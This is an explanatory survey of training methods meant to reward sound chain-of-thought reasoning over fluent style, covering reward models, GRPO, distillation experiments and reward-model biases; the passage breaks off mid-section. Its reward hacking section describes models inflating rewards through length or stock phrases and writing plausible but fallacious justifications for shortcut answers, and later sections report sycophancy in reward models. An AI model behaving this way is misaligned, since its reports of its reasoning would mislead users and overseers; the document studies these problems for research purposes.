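# Fine-tuning language models to reward connected reasoning over fluent text

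## What these objectives try to reward and how fine-tuning works

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further, using a smaller set of examples or scores for its own output, to make it follow instructions or solve problems. Many fine-tuned models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers want this reasoning to be sound, but training can also produce text that merely reads well. This surface fluency consists of grammar, confidence, layout, length and expert phrasing, and a text can have all of these while its content is wrong.

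Forecasting tournaments show how easily readers mistake fluency for quality, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 55,000 forecasts with written rationales from a 2011–2015 geopolitical tournament. Human ratings of the rationales correlated at 0.62 with the square root of their word count, yet length had almost no correlation with the accuracy of individual forecasts. On the same subsample, the human ratings correlated with accuracy at only 0.07, while a score based on reasoning patterns detected by a language model reached 0.23.

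Forecasters who wrote more were somewhat more accurate over a whole season (a correlation of 0.24), so length was of some use as a sign of accuracy. In a second dataset, human ratings of helpfulness did about as well as the pattern score on single forecasts, so the weakness of human raters probably varies with the setting.

### Five properties and four responses

No established training objective is called "integrative reasoning". Karvetski and colleagues use the phrase in their label for one of six families of markers in human explanations, a mixed family that includes dialectical reasoning, abstract wording and the use of the first person. In plain terms, it means reasoning that brings all the relevant facts or considerations together in steps that support the conclusion. That definition is too loose to test, but it contains five properties that researchers can check separately: valid steps,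 use of all the relevant premises, an answer that depends on the reasoning, reasoning that another reader can follow to the answer, and a fair weighing of competing considerations.

A small problem makes the first four concrete. Pens cost £2 for three. Ana buys 12 and pays with £10. What is her change?

| Response | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A careful calculation settles this. 12 ÷ 2 = £6, so Ana's change is £4." | Polished and wrong |
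| 2 | "12 pens is four sets. Four sets cost £8. Change is £2." | Plain and valid |
| 3 | "Comparing the two key quantities gives a clear result. 12 − 10 = 2, so Ana's change is £2." | Polished and invalid, with the right answer |
| 4 | The same words as Response 2 | The model had fixed its answer before writing |

A step is valid if it follows from the problem or from earlier steps. Response 3 fails this test because subtracting ten pounds from twelve pens is meaningless, yet it would pass a check of the final answer. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) built FineLogic, a test framework for logical reasoning, because benchmarks that score only final answers don't measure the quality of the reasoning process. FineLogic scores the soundness of individual steps as well as overall accuracy, and it also probes the model's internal representations.

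Using all the relevant premises is a separate requirement. Response 1 never uses the fact that £2 buys three pens. Response 2's sums are all correct, but if the shop took £1 off any order of ten or more pens, its answer would be wrong by £1 because it leaves out the discount. One way to test whether a response uses a premise is to change the premise and see whether the working changes too.

The answer depends on the reasoning when the model uses the written steps to reach it. In Response 4 it does not, because the steps justify an answer the model had already chosen. Researchers test for such cases, for instance by cutting the chain of thought short and checking whether the answer changes.

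Reasoning is followable when another reader, given the working without the final answer, reaches the same answer as the model. The working does not have to be correct. For example, anyone who does the sums in Response 1 will get £4. Agreement between the working and the answer is still informative. In the forecasting data, whether the rationale matched the forecaster's number had the largest positive weight in the combined score.

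Unlike the pens problem, the question of whether a city should close its main street to cars requires weighing considerations on several sides, and no calculation can settle it. A good answer presents each consideration without overstating or understating it and explains how they trade off. Weighing considerations is the hardest of the five properties to test because there is usually no agreed answer to check against.

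Responses 2 and 4 have identical words, so no human or machine can tell them apart by reading them. A careful enough reader could in principle check the other four properties from the text alone, but dependence is a fact about how the model produced the text, so checking it requires an experiment on the model.

### An older scale for weighing considerations

Psychologists have tried for decades to measure something close to the fair weighing of considerations in human speech and writing. Their construct, integrative complexity, has two parts. *Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) defines differentiation as perceiving different dimensions of a subject or taking different perspectives on it, and integration as developing connections among them. Scorers infer integration from references to trade-offs, a synthesis, or a broader concept that covers those dimensions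 or perspectives. Differentiation can occur without integration, but not the reverse. Scorers usually work on a scale from 1 to 7, and they qualify by reaching 85% agreement with an expert, or a correlation of 0.85, typically after a workshop of up to two weeks.

The scale measures the structure of thought, not its content, so a passage that elaborately ties together several false claims could score well. This makes the scale at best a partial measure of good weighing. It doesn't measure wording either. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, explain that a phrase such as "on the other hand" may alert a scorer to differentiation, which would earn a 3, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for that score. The 1992 chapter reports significant correlations between complexity scores and word count, sentence length and the use of long words,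 but these accounted for only a small part of the variation.

*The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (2019) presents a machine-learning model that scores integrative complexity from features of syntax. On the official test for scorers, it beat earlier automated methods by almost 25% on F1, a standard measure of classification accuracy. No published work seems to have fine-tuned a language model to write text that scores higher on the scale.

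The nearest training objective, in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), rewards a response for covering the range of perspectives people hold on a question. The model first writes a list of perspectives, one per line, and then a summary that presents them in connected prose. A similarity model compares the list with a reference set of human perspectives and keeps the pairs in which each item is the other's best match and the similarity passes a threshold. The main reward is coverage, the share of reference perspectives that are matched, so a list that matches six out of eight earns 0.75. The model also gets a much smaller reward, at most 0.05 for the listed lines, for following a fixed template.

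Coverage depends only on the list, and the summary is for the user. In the psychologists' terms, this rewards differentiation. Coverage stays the same if the summary also explains how two perspectives conflict, or what accepting one would require giving up from the other. The list is scored because short, separate lines are easier to match reliably than prose, but this leaves out integration, the part of the task that integrative complexity is named after.

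### Three training signals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine the probability it assigns to each possible next word. The model being trained is called the policy. Developers need a quantity that training can increase or decrease, and most objectives in this field use one or more of three such quantities.

The simplest comes from examples. In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good responses to a set of prompts, and the policy learns to predict those responses word by word:

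loss = −Σ log P(word | prompt, earlier words of the response)

The sum runs over the words of the response (strictly, its tokens, which are words or pieces of words). A word adds about 0.11 to the loss if the policy gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the policy gave it 0.1. Training changes the parameters to reduce the total. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training, developers usually leave the prompt's words out of the sum so that the model learns how to respond rather than how to ask. A few thousand high-quality examples can be enough within one domain, though one recent open dataset of reasoning examples contains about 20 billion tokens.

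The formula has no term for truth or validity. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes a fundamental mismatch between standards such as correctness and the objective of pretraining, the first stage of training on raw text. The paper is about models that have not been fine-tuned, but supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss on a narrower set of text. This loss cannot compensate for wrong responses in the training examples, so correctness depends on which examples developers choose. If they filter out wrong responses, the model will tend to produce right ones by imitation.

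A second signal comes from comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to give the chosen response the higher score. The usual method rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assigns each response a positive strength and takes the chance that a judge prefers A to B to be A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score allows the score to be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength then leaves an expression that contains only the difference between the two scores. This expression is the sigmoid function, σ, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to lowering

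loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

When the two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. When the chosen response leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability or the loss, so a high score means only that a response would probably beat others. The winner of a comparison may still be a bad response.

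The loss also contains no information about why the annotator preferred one response. Lambert illustrates a comparison with two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. The chosen one names Rayleigh scattering and specifies which wavelengths scatter more. The rejected one is vague about the mechanism and ends with "it's basically just physics", so it is worse in both content and style. A reward model trained on that pair could lower its loss by learning either difference, and adding many more pairs in which better content comes with better style would not change this. In practice, reward models often favour style.

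The third signal compares the policy's responses with one another. In group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt. Each receives a reward, which may come from a reward model, a program that checks the final answer, or some other source. The method then computes an advantage for each response:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

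The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. Suppose two responses out of eight are correct and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the words in responses with positive advantages more probable and the words in the others less probable. If all eight earn the same reward, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

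The basic form of GRPO assigns the same advantage to every word in a response. When a response scores well despite a false step, training makes that step more probable along with the steps that led to the result. GRPO also doesn't specify where the rewards come from, so two developers can use it to train for quite different things.

In the pens example, Response 2 and Response 4 have the same text, so none of the three signals can distinguish them if it is computed from the text alone. As training examples, they add the same terms to the next-word loss. A reward model that reads only the prompt and the response gives them equal scores, so it predicts that each has a probability of exactly one half of being preferred. In GRPO, equal rewards produce equal advantages. To reward the model behind Response 2 and not the one behind Response 4, a developer has to compute the reward from something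 besides the text.

### Reward hacking

A reward nearly always stands in for something harder to measure. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what its designers wanted to measure. It doesn't require any intention to cheat, because if a feature of the text raises the reward and the policy sometimes produces it, training will make that feature more common.

The measures of good reasoning described so far would all be open to this. A policy trained to please raters like those in the forecasting tournament could raise its reward by writing longer rationales. If an automated complexity scorer gave weight to connecting phrases, adding "on the other hand" would raise the score whether or not a second consideration followed. A summary could earn a higher coverage reward and still be a string of unconnected opinions.

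*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) gives a theoretical account of a model rewarded only for a correct final answer. Such a model may learn a shortcut to the answer and then write a plausible but fallacious justification for it. Xu calls this the "clever slacker" problem and treats it as a rational response to an incomplete reward rather than a training malfunction.

Xu shows that if no reward changes by more than a small amount ε, the best total reward a policy can expect changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. But the behaviour that achieves the best total can change abruptly. For example, two routes to a correct answer, one through valid steps and one through a shortcut, might each earn a reward of 1, so that the reward favours neither. If the shortcut is shorter, a bonus of 0.01 for brevity would make it the only optimal route,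 while the same bonus for valid steps instead would make the valid route the only optimal one.

This can help a designer as well as hurt, since a small, well-aimed addition to the reward may be enough to get valid working. However, the argument is about optimal policies, and actual training only approaches an optimum, so how sharp the jumps are in practice is an empirical question. Xu also proves that rewarding some randomness in the policy's choices smooths out the jumps but makes its behaviour more random.

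Another common safeguard in training from human preferences is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning began. Lambert gives the objective as the expected reward minus β times the distance between the policy's word probabilities and those of the reference model. The penalty makes the policy less likely to drift into strange text that happens to score well. It does not correct the reward itself, and a larger β restricts useful changes as well as reward hacking.

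## Training on demonstrations: what imitation copies

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns only from the examples developers give it. Good examples of reasoning usually read well too, so a model that imitates them could pick up the reasoning, the style or both. To separate these, some researchers compare readers' opinions of the trained model with its scores on tests that have fixed answers. Others damage the examples, for instance by shuffling their steps, and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

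### Imitating ChatGPT

By early 2023, many developers were fine-tuning smaller open models on ChatGPT's answers. One group claimed that its model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested how much ability this imitation transfers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected ChatGPT dialogues that users had posted online, added answers from two other public sources, and trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

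However, on tests with fixed answers (exam questions, programming problems and factual questions), the models did no better than before the imitation training, and adding more imitation data did not help. On some tests they got worse. For example, the 13-billion-parameter model's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

The two measures diverged because the models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the base model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT wrote one. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one answer about learning algorithms, the imitation model reproduced ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was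 completely inaccurate. Crowdworkers without expertise or much time could easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. The human comparison left out programming prompts because crowdworkers could not review them reliably.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow target. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions in the style of Natural Questions, its score rose from 20% to 27%. They concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. Using a larger base model also raised scores far more than adding imitation data did.

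### Distillation from reasoning models

Imitation later produced much larger gains in mathematics and programming. Reasoning models write long chains of thought in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes abandon it. Developers use these chains, often called traces, as training examples for other models, a practice known as distillation.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 17,000 traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy rose from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 48.9% to 57.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. They tried eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and seven improved noticeably.

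Even smaller models can benefit. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to maths problems. Its score on a version of LiveCodeBench rose from 19.8% to 29.4%, although the training set contained no programming problems.

Since 2023, base models had become stronger, the examples had shifted towards problems with checkable answers, and developers now usually discarded traces that ended in a wrong answer. The kind of example also mattered. When Li and colleagues trained their model on short worked solutions, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Training on about 4,600 long traces instead raised it to 89.2%.

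The older view that fine-tuning brings out existing ability still explains part of this. Li and colleagues compared each distilled model with its original, giving the original several attempts per problem and counting the problem as solved if a checker found any correct attempt. The distilled models did about as well in one attempt as the originals did in 2 to 16. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved under 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, gained little from distillation.

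### Damaging the content or the structure

To find out what a model learns from a long trace, Li and colleagues started with 4,618 correct maths traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model. They made altered versions of this dataset and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each. Some alterations changed the content within steps. Others removed, replaced or reordered whole steps but left the final written solution after the chain of thought intact.

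| Training examples | Average on four maths tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning keywords, such as "wait", removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

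Li and colleagues report an average of 56.7 for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2. Relative to 54.2, training on traces with wrong answers produced nearly three quarters of the gain from training on correct traces, while shuffling the steps removed more than four fifths of that gain. The smaller differences are uncertain. For example, most of the 3.2-point gap between correct and wrong-answer traces comes from three AIME problems.

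Models trained on demonstrations with deleted or shuffled steps still learned to sound like reasoning models. After Li and colleagues deleted 67% of the steps, the trained model used 45 times as many reasoning keywords as the original and wrote nine times as much text, but its average score was 53.5%. When they shuffled the steps, over 92% of the trained model's responses opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. These phrases alone clearly did not produce the gains.

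Li and colleagues conclude that the logical structure of the traces matters more than the content of individual steps. This distinction is useful but slightly oversimplified, because content matters a great deal once every digit is random, and replacing a step with one from another problem changes both content and structure. A wrong final answer also doesn't mean that most of the steps are wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that wrong-answer traces from a stronger model can be better training examples than correct solutions written by people. It attributes this partly to the valid steps in many of these traces and partly to the traces being closer to what the learner itself would write.

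Yu and colleagues tested wrong answers on a larger scale. They had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems, of which 22,222 had correct final answers and 25,778 had wrong ones. They then trained several models on each set separately. Training on the wrong set improved scores on maths tests by 94.7% as much as training on the correct set. One model's accuracy rose even on the problems it had trained on, where memorising the wrong answers would have lowered it. It gained 21.5 points on those problems after training only on wrong answers, compared with 23.3 points after training on correct ones.

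This comparison may be biased, since hard problems produce more wrong solutions and are therefore overrepresented in the wrong-answer set. However, Yu and colleagues also got most of the usual gain by training models only on problems the models could already solve, which suggests that difficulty was not essential. In a smaller experiment in *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, while one trained on only the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3%. But this gap is only two problems, and the filtered set was also smaller and had lost many of the longest traces.

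Yu and colleagues also found a clue to how models learn long-range structure. They compared the standard loss, −log *p*, with −*p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the next word of the example. The standard loss corrects the model 1/*p* times as strongly as −*p* does, so a word with a probability of 0.1 has ten times as much influence. The −*p* loss worked better on short solutions averaging 426 tokens, but much worse than the standard loss on traces averaging 9,062 tokens.

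Their explanation is that long traces contain many turning points, such as dropping an approach, where the next word is hard to predict, and that the alternative loss gives these words too little weight. Consistent with this, two models trained on the long traces with the alternative loss averaged more than 20,000 tokens per response, compared with about 13,000 or 14,000 with the standard loss, as if they had not learned when to stop.

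### Traces that belong to another problem

A second group, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), asked in *Beyond Semantics* whether a trace has to be about the right problem. They trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace was a log from A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A\* takes from its list the unexplored cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining, then adds that cell's neighbours to the list. Because the log records each operation with coordinates and distances, a program can replay it and find any invalid step.

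The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch. One learned from 500,000 mazes with correct traces. Another learned from the same mazes and paths, but each maze came with the trace from a different maze. On new mazes of the same type, the model trained on correct traces found a valid path 79.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on swapped traces and 10.0% for a model trained on paths alone. None of the traces produced by the model trained on swapped traces were valid.

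On mazes with randomly scattered walls, a second pair of models showed an even larger advantage for swapped traces, at 89.1% against 56.2%. This advantage persisted when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting values. In a smaller experiment, swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them restored it to the original level or higher. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency in the traces matters more than their meaning.

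### Whether the results conflict

These findings seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose model dropped below its original score when trained on traces from other problems. But a swapped maze trace is coherent in itself, whereas Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems in one trace. The experiments also differ in task, model size and earlier training. Two further experiments help to separate these factors.

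One is in the appendix of *Beyond Semantics*. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the maze experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a large body of text, and wrote the search logs as English sentences. The other is in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which shares two co-authors with the maze study. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial school arithmetic problems. The quantities each problem requires are known, so a program can check every step.

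| Task and model | Answers only (%) | Correct traces (%) | Unrelated traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mazes, 380M, from scratch | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Mazes with long corridors, 380M, from scratch | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Familiar mazes, 8B, pretrained | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Mazes with long corridors, 8B, pretrained | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Arithmetic with 15 operations, 124M, from scratch | 24.7 | 98.8 | 19.9 |
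| Competition maths, 32B, pretrained | 49.5 | 66.3 | 44.5 |

The maze models trained only on the familiar type, so the corridor mazes test whether they can generalise. In the last row, "answers only" means that Li and colleagues deleted every reasoning step but kept the final written solution.

For the pretrained maze model, training on answers alone raised accuracy as much as training on swapped traces did, so the improvement cannot be credited to the swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main experiment because swapped traces raised accuracy far above the original model's 1.3%. Correct traces made little difference on familiar mazes, where answers alone already reached 99.7%, but they added 21 points on the corridor mazes. On cave-like mazes with loops, the answers-only model did best, at 61.5%, compared with 53.4% with correct traces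 and 38.1% with swapped ones.

The arithmetic results rule out small size and training from scratch as a full explanation. The arithmetic model was even smaller than the maze model and also started from random values, yet it did slightly worse when trained on swapped traces than when trained without traces. On problems with 20 operations, more than any in its training set, the model scored 83.3% when trained on correct traces and 16.5% when trained on swapped ones, barely above the 15% from always answering zero.

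The type of task probably accounts for much of the difference. A path through a maze is a long answer in which each cell must border the previous one, so writing the path is already a kind of step-by-step working. The answer to an arithmetic problem is a single number, so the intermediate results must either appear in the trace or be computed inside the model. Swapped maze traces also contain general information about the domain, such as which cells border each other. A model trained from scratch may need to learn this information, which a pretrained model may already have. That would explain why the benefit disappeared in the larger model, but no experiment here tests this explanation directly.

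Puduppully and colleagues also found that a useful trace need not be readable. When they scrambled the words in the first 10% of sentences in each trace, accuracy on 20-operation problems was 83.9%, about the same as with clean traces, although none of the model's own traces passed the checker. With 30% scrambled, accuracy fell to 43.5%, still well above the 18.0% with no trace. The scrambled sentences kept the right names and numbers for the problem, and the later sentences were intact.

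The results conflict less than they appear to. In the pretrained models and in arithmetic, traces helped when they carried information about the problem and most of their steps were in a workable order. Scattered errors and some unreadable text did little harm. The small maze models are the exception, and their result may not hold for other models or tasks.

### Valid examples and invalid output

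Most of these experiments measured only whether the final answer was right, so they don't show that the learner's reasoning was valid. Puduppully and colleagues could check the reasoning too. Their main model had trained only on valid traces, and on problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations the share was 31.6%. About half of those invalid traces had no errors in grammar or arithmetic, and nearly all of these failed because a step used the wrong quantity. Someone who read such a trace without comparing it with the problem would have found nothing wrong. The maze models showed a similar decline on harder problems.

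The model also copied how much its examples calculated. The standard examples calculated only the quantities that the question required, and at 15 operations 99.9% of the model's traces did the same. After training on examples that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40.2% of traces kept to the required quantities. Even the standard model was partly following a routine, because when Puduppully and colleagues changed only the question in a problem, it sometimes calculated quantities that only the original question needed. In larger problems, the share of correctly answered questions with unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Using the relevant premises in familiar problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can select them in general.

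The most effective training examples can be hard for people to follow. In the question-answering experiments in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces were the most accurate, but people rated those traces the least interpretable of the types tested and gave them 4.59 out of 5 for mental effort. Traces that broke each question into simple parts were easier to interpret but led to lower accuracy.

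### The four responses as training examples

Training with next-word loss teaches a model to reproduce the text of whichever of the four responses to the pens problem it is trained on. If a developer trains a model on Response 1, the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write "12 ÷ 2 = £6". Training on Response 3 likewise makes the model more likely to write its meaningless subtraction. The usual filter keeps only examples with correct final answers, so it would remove Response 1 but keep Response 3.

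Response 1 is still not a good example to train on, even though training on wrong-answer traces has worked. The errors in a large set of traces probably vary, so the model has no consistent mistake to learn, while sound habits such as breaking a problem into parts recur. If thousands of examples contained the mistake of dividing by the price instead of the number of pens in a set, the model would probably learn that too.

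Training on Response 4 has the same effect as training on Response 2, because the learner has no access to how the writer of an example reached the answer. Demonstrations can still affect whether a model uses its own reasoning. Training on a few expert traces before reinforcement learning can make the model rely more on its reasoning and make that reasoning easier to follow.

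## Preference reward models: correct content against polished style

Demonstrations give a model text to copy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model instead learns from the scores a reward model gives its responses, and those scores can reflect style as well as content.

Length is the best-documented case. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer response wins 56–63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. *RRM* (2024) notes that if the winning response were longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model could reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens.

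### The RM-Bench grid

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model has learned to prefer correct content or polished style by varying the two separately. Each of its 1,327 items has a prompt, a correct response and a subtly wrong one. The prompts cover general chat, maths, programming and safety. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct response and then a copy containing a factual error, and human annotators checked both. For maths and programming, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o solutions and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

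In earlier tests, a strong model often wrote the better response and a weak model the worse one, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes another shortcut in RewardBench, the most widely used of these tests. In RewardBench's maths questions, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box, while the rejected answer puts it after the word "Answer".

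GPT-4o's default responses were detailed and used Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each one into a detailed plain-text version and a short summary as well. Pairing the three correct versions with the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons:

| Correct response | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
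| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the top right cell, the plainest correct response is compared with the most polished wrong one. For example, one prompt is about what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The correct response explains in one sentence that this thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong response substitutes quantum entanglement for superposition but has bold terms, a heading and several paragraphs. The reward model passes if it gives the one-sentence response the higher score.

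Liu and colleagues report one reward model's scores for a simplified version of this comparison. A correct sentence scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

A large gap between easy and hard accuracy is a sign of style bias, because a reward model that scored responses only on content would do equally well on the easy, normal and hard cells. One that always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on the easy cells and 0% on the hard ones, and would perform at chance on the normal ones.

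In the pens problem, choosing between Response 1 (polished and wrong) and Response 2 (plain and valid) is a hard comparison. RM-Bench labels maths solutions by their final answers, so it would class Response 3 as correct. It therefore tests whether a reward model can pick out right answers despite differences in style, but provides little evidence of whether the model can recognise valid steps.

### Scores in 2024 and since

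Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy, 70.1%, but it scored 46.6% on the hard cells, below the 50% expected from guessing. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward, more than 40 times larger, averaged 69.5%.

Hard scores also varied widely between subjects. The Skywork model scored 34% on hard chat comparisons, 28% in maths and 31% in programming, which means it chose the polished wrong solution about seven times in ten in maths and programming. Its overall hard score was higher only because it did very well on safety, where the two responses differ more obviously, since one usually refuses and the other complies.

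Newer reward models do much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a series of models trained on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. People checked some of the pairs, and language models then judged others, using the human-checked pairs as a guide. An experimental version also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Average (%) |
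|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen version (8B) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama version (8B) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| The same, with relabelled pairs added | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

Careful selection seems to explain more of this progress than the amount of data does. In tests on an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unselected pairs brought no improvement. In one round of selection, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. The base model matters too, since the Qwen and Llama versions have the same size and training data but differ by 16 points on the hard cells. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports that a new evaluator built on a 27-billion-parameter language model averaged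 91.5%, slightly below the 92.8% of the 2025 Llama version.

The Skywork V2 models improved on the normal cells as well as the hard ones, so they became better at spotting errors even when style gave no misleading cue. A reward model can also lose some of its style bias without getting better at spotting errors. Wang and colleagues trained one from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change its loss on the easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then calculated weights intended to make the model worse on the easy comparisons and better on the hard ones, and retrained it with those weights.

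Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Normal accuracy barely changed, from 70.6% to 69.1%. The retrained model relied less on style but was no better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones. Since RM-Bench supplied the targets for the weights, the gain in hard accuracy is not an independent test of the method.

### Biases that remain

A good RM-Bench score doesn't rule out other biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examines five reward models: three from the Skywork V2 series, one from AllenAI and an older one built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

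A test for length bias used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. For each problem, it compared a wrong solution with two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a padded version averaging 477. The wrong solutions averaged 184 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons. The DeBERTa model chose it more often when it was padded, which is the familiar bias. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

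The other tests found more problems:

- **Hedging.** Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.
- **Order.** The position of the correct answer in a list of options affected the scores of all five models.
- **Agreement with the user.** Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
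- **Familiar style.** Scores rose or fell with how typical a response was of a particular language model.

To test whether reward models favour particular language models' styles, Fein and colleagues scored 4,800 responses to real users' prompts. They calculated how probable each response was under ten language models, and compared each model's figure with the median of the others. A response that is unusually probable under Qwen, for instance, probably resembles Qwen's writing. The correlations between this relative probability and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. This could distort training, because a policy might earn a higher reward by moving towards a favoured model's phrasing.

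Some of these biases are easy to reduce. A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, *h*, and usually calculates the score as *w · h* + *b*, where *w* holds the weights and *b* is a constant. Fein and colleagues averaged *h* over long correct solutions and over short correct ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *p* that stands for length. They then removed that direction from every response:

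new *h* = *h* − (*p · h*)*p*

After this edit, moving a response along *p* no longer affects its score. The edit narrowed the length gap. Similar edits reduced the bias against hedging and, in most cases, the bias towards certain positions. Applying all three edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Agreement with the user was harder to correct. An edit that made a reward model less likely to accept wrong suggestions also made it less likely to accept right ones. Both kinds of agreement apparently lie along much the same direction, so removing that direction loses useful information. Fein and colleagues also classify the preference for familiar styles as hard to correct.

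### Choosing a correction for each dataset

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar edit but selects its direction, strength and target automatically. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy (agreeing with or deferring to the user).

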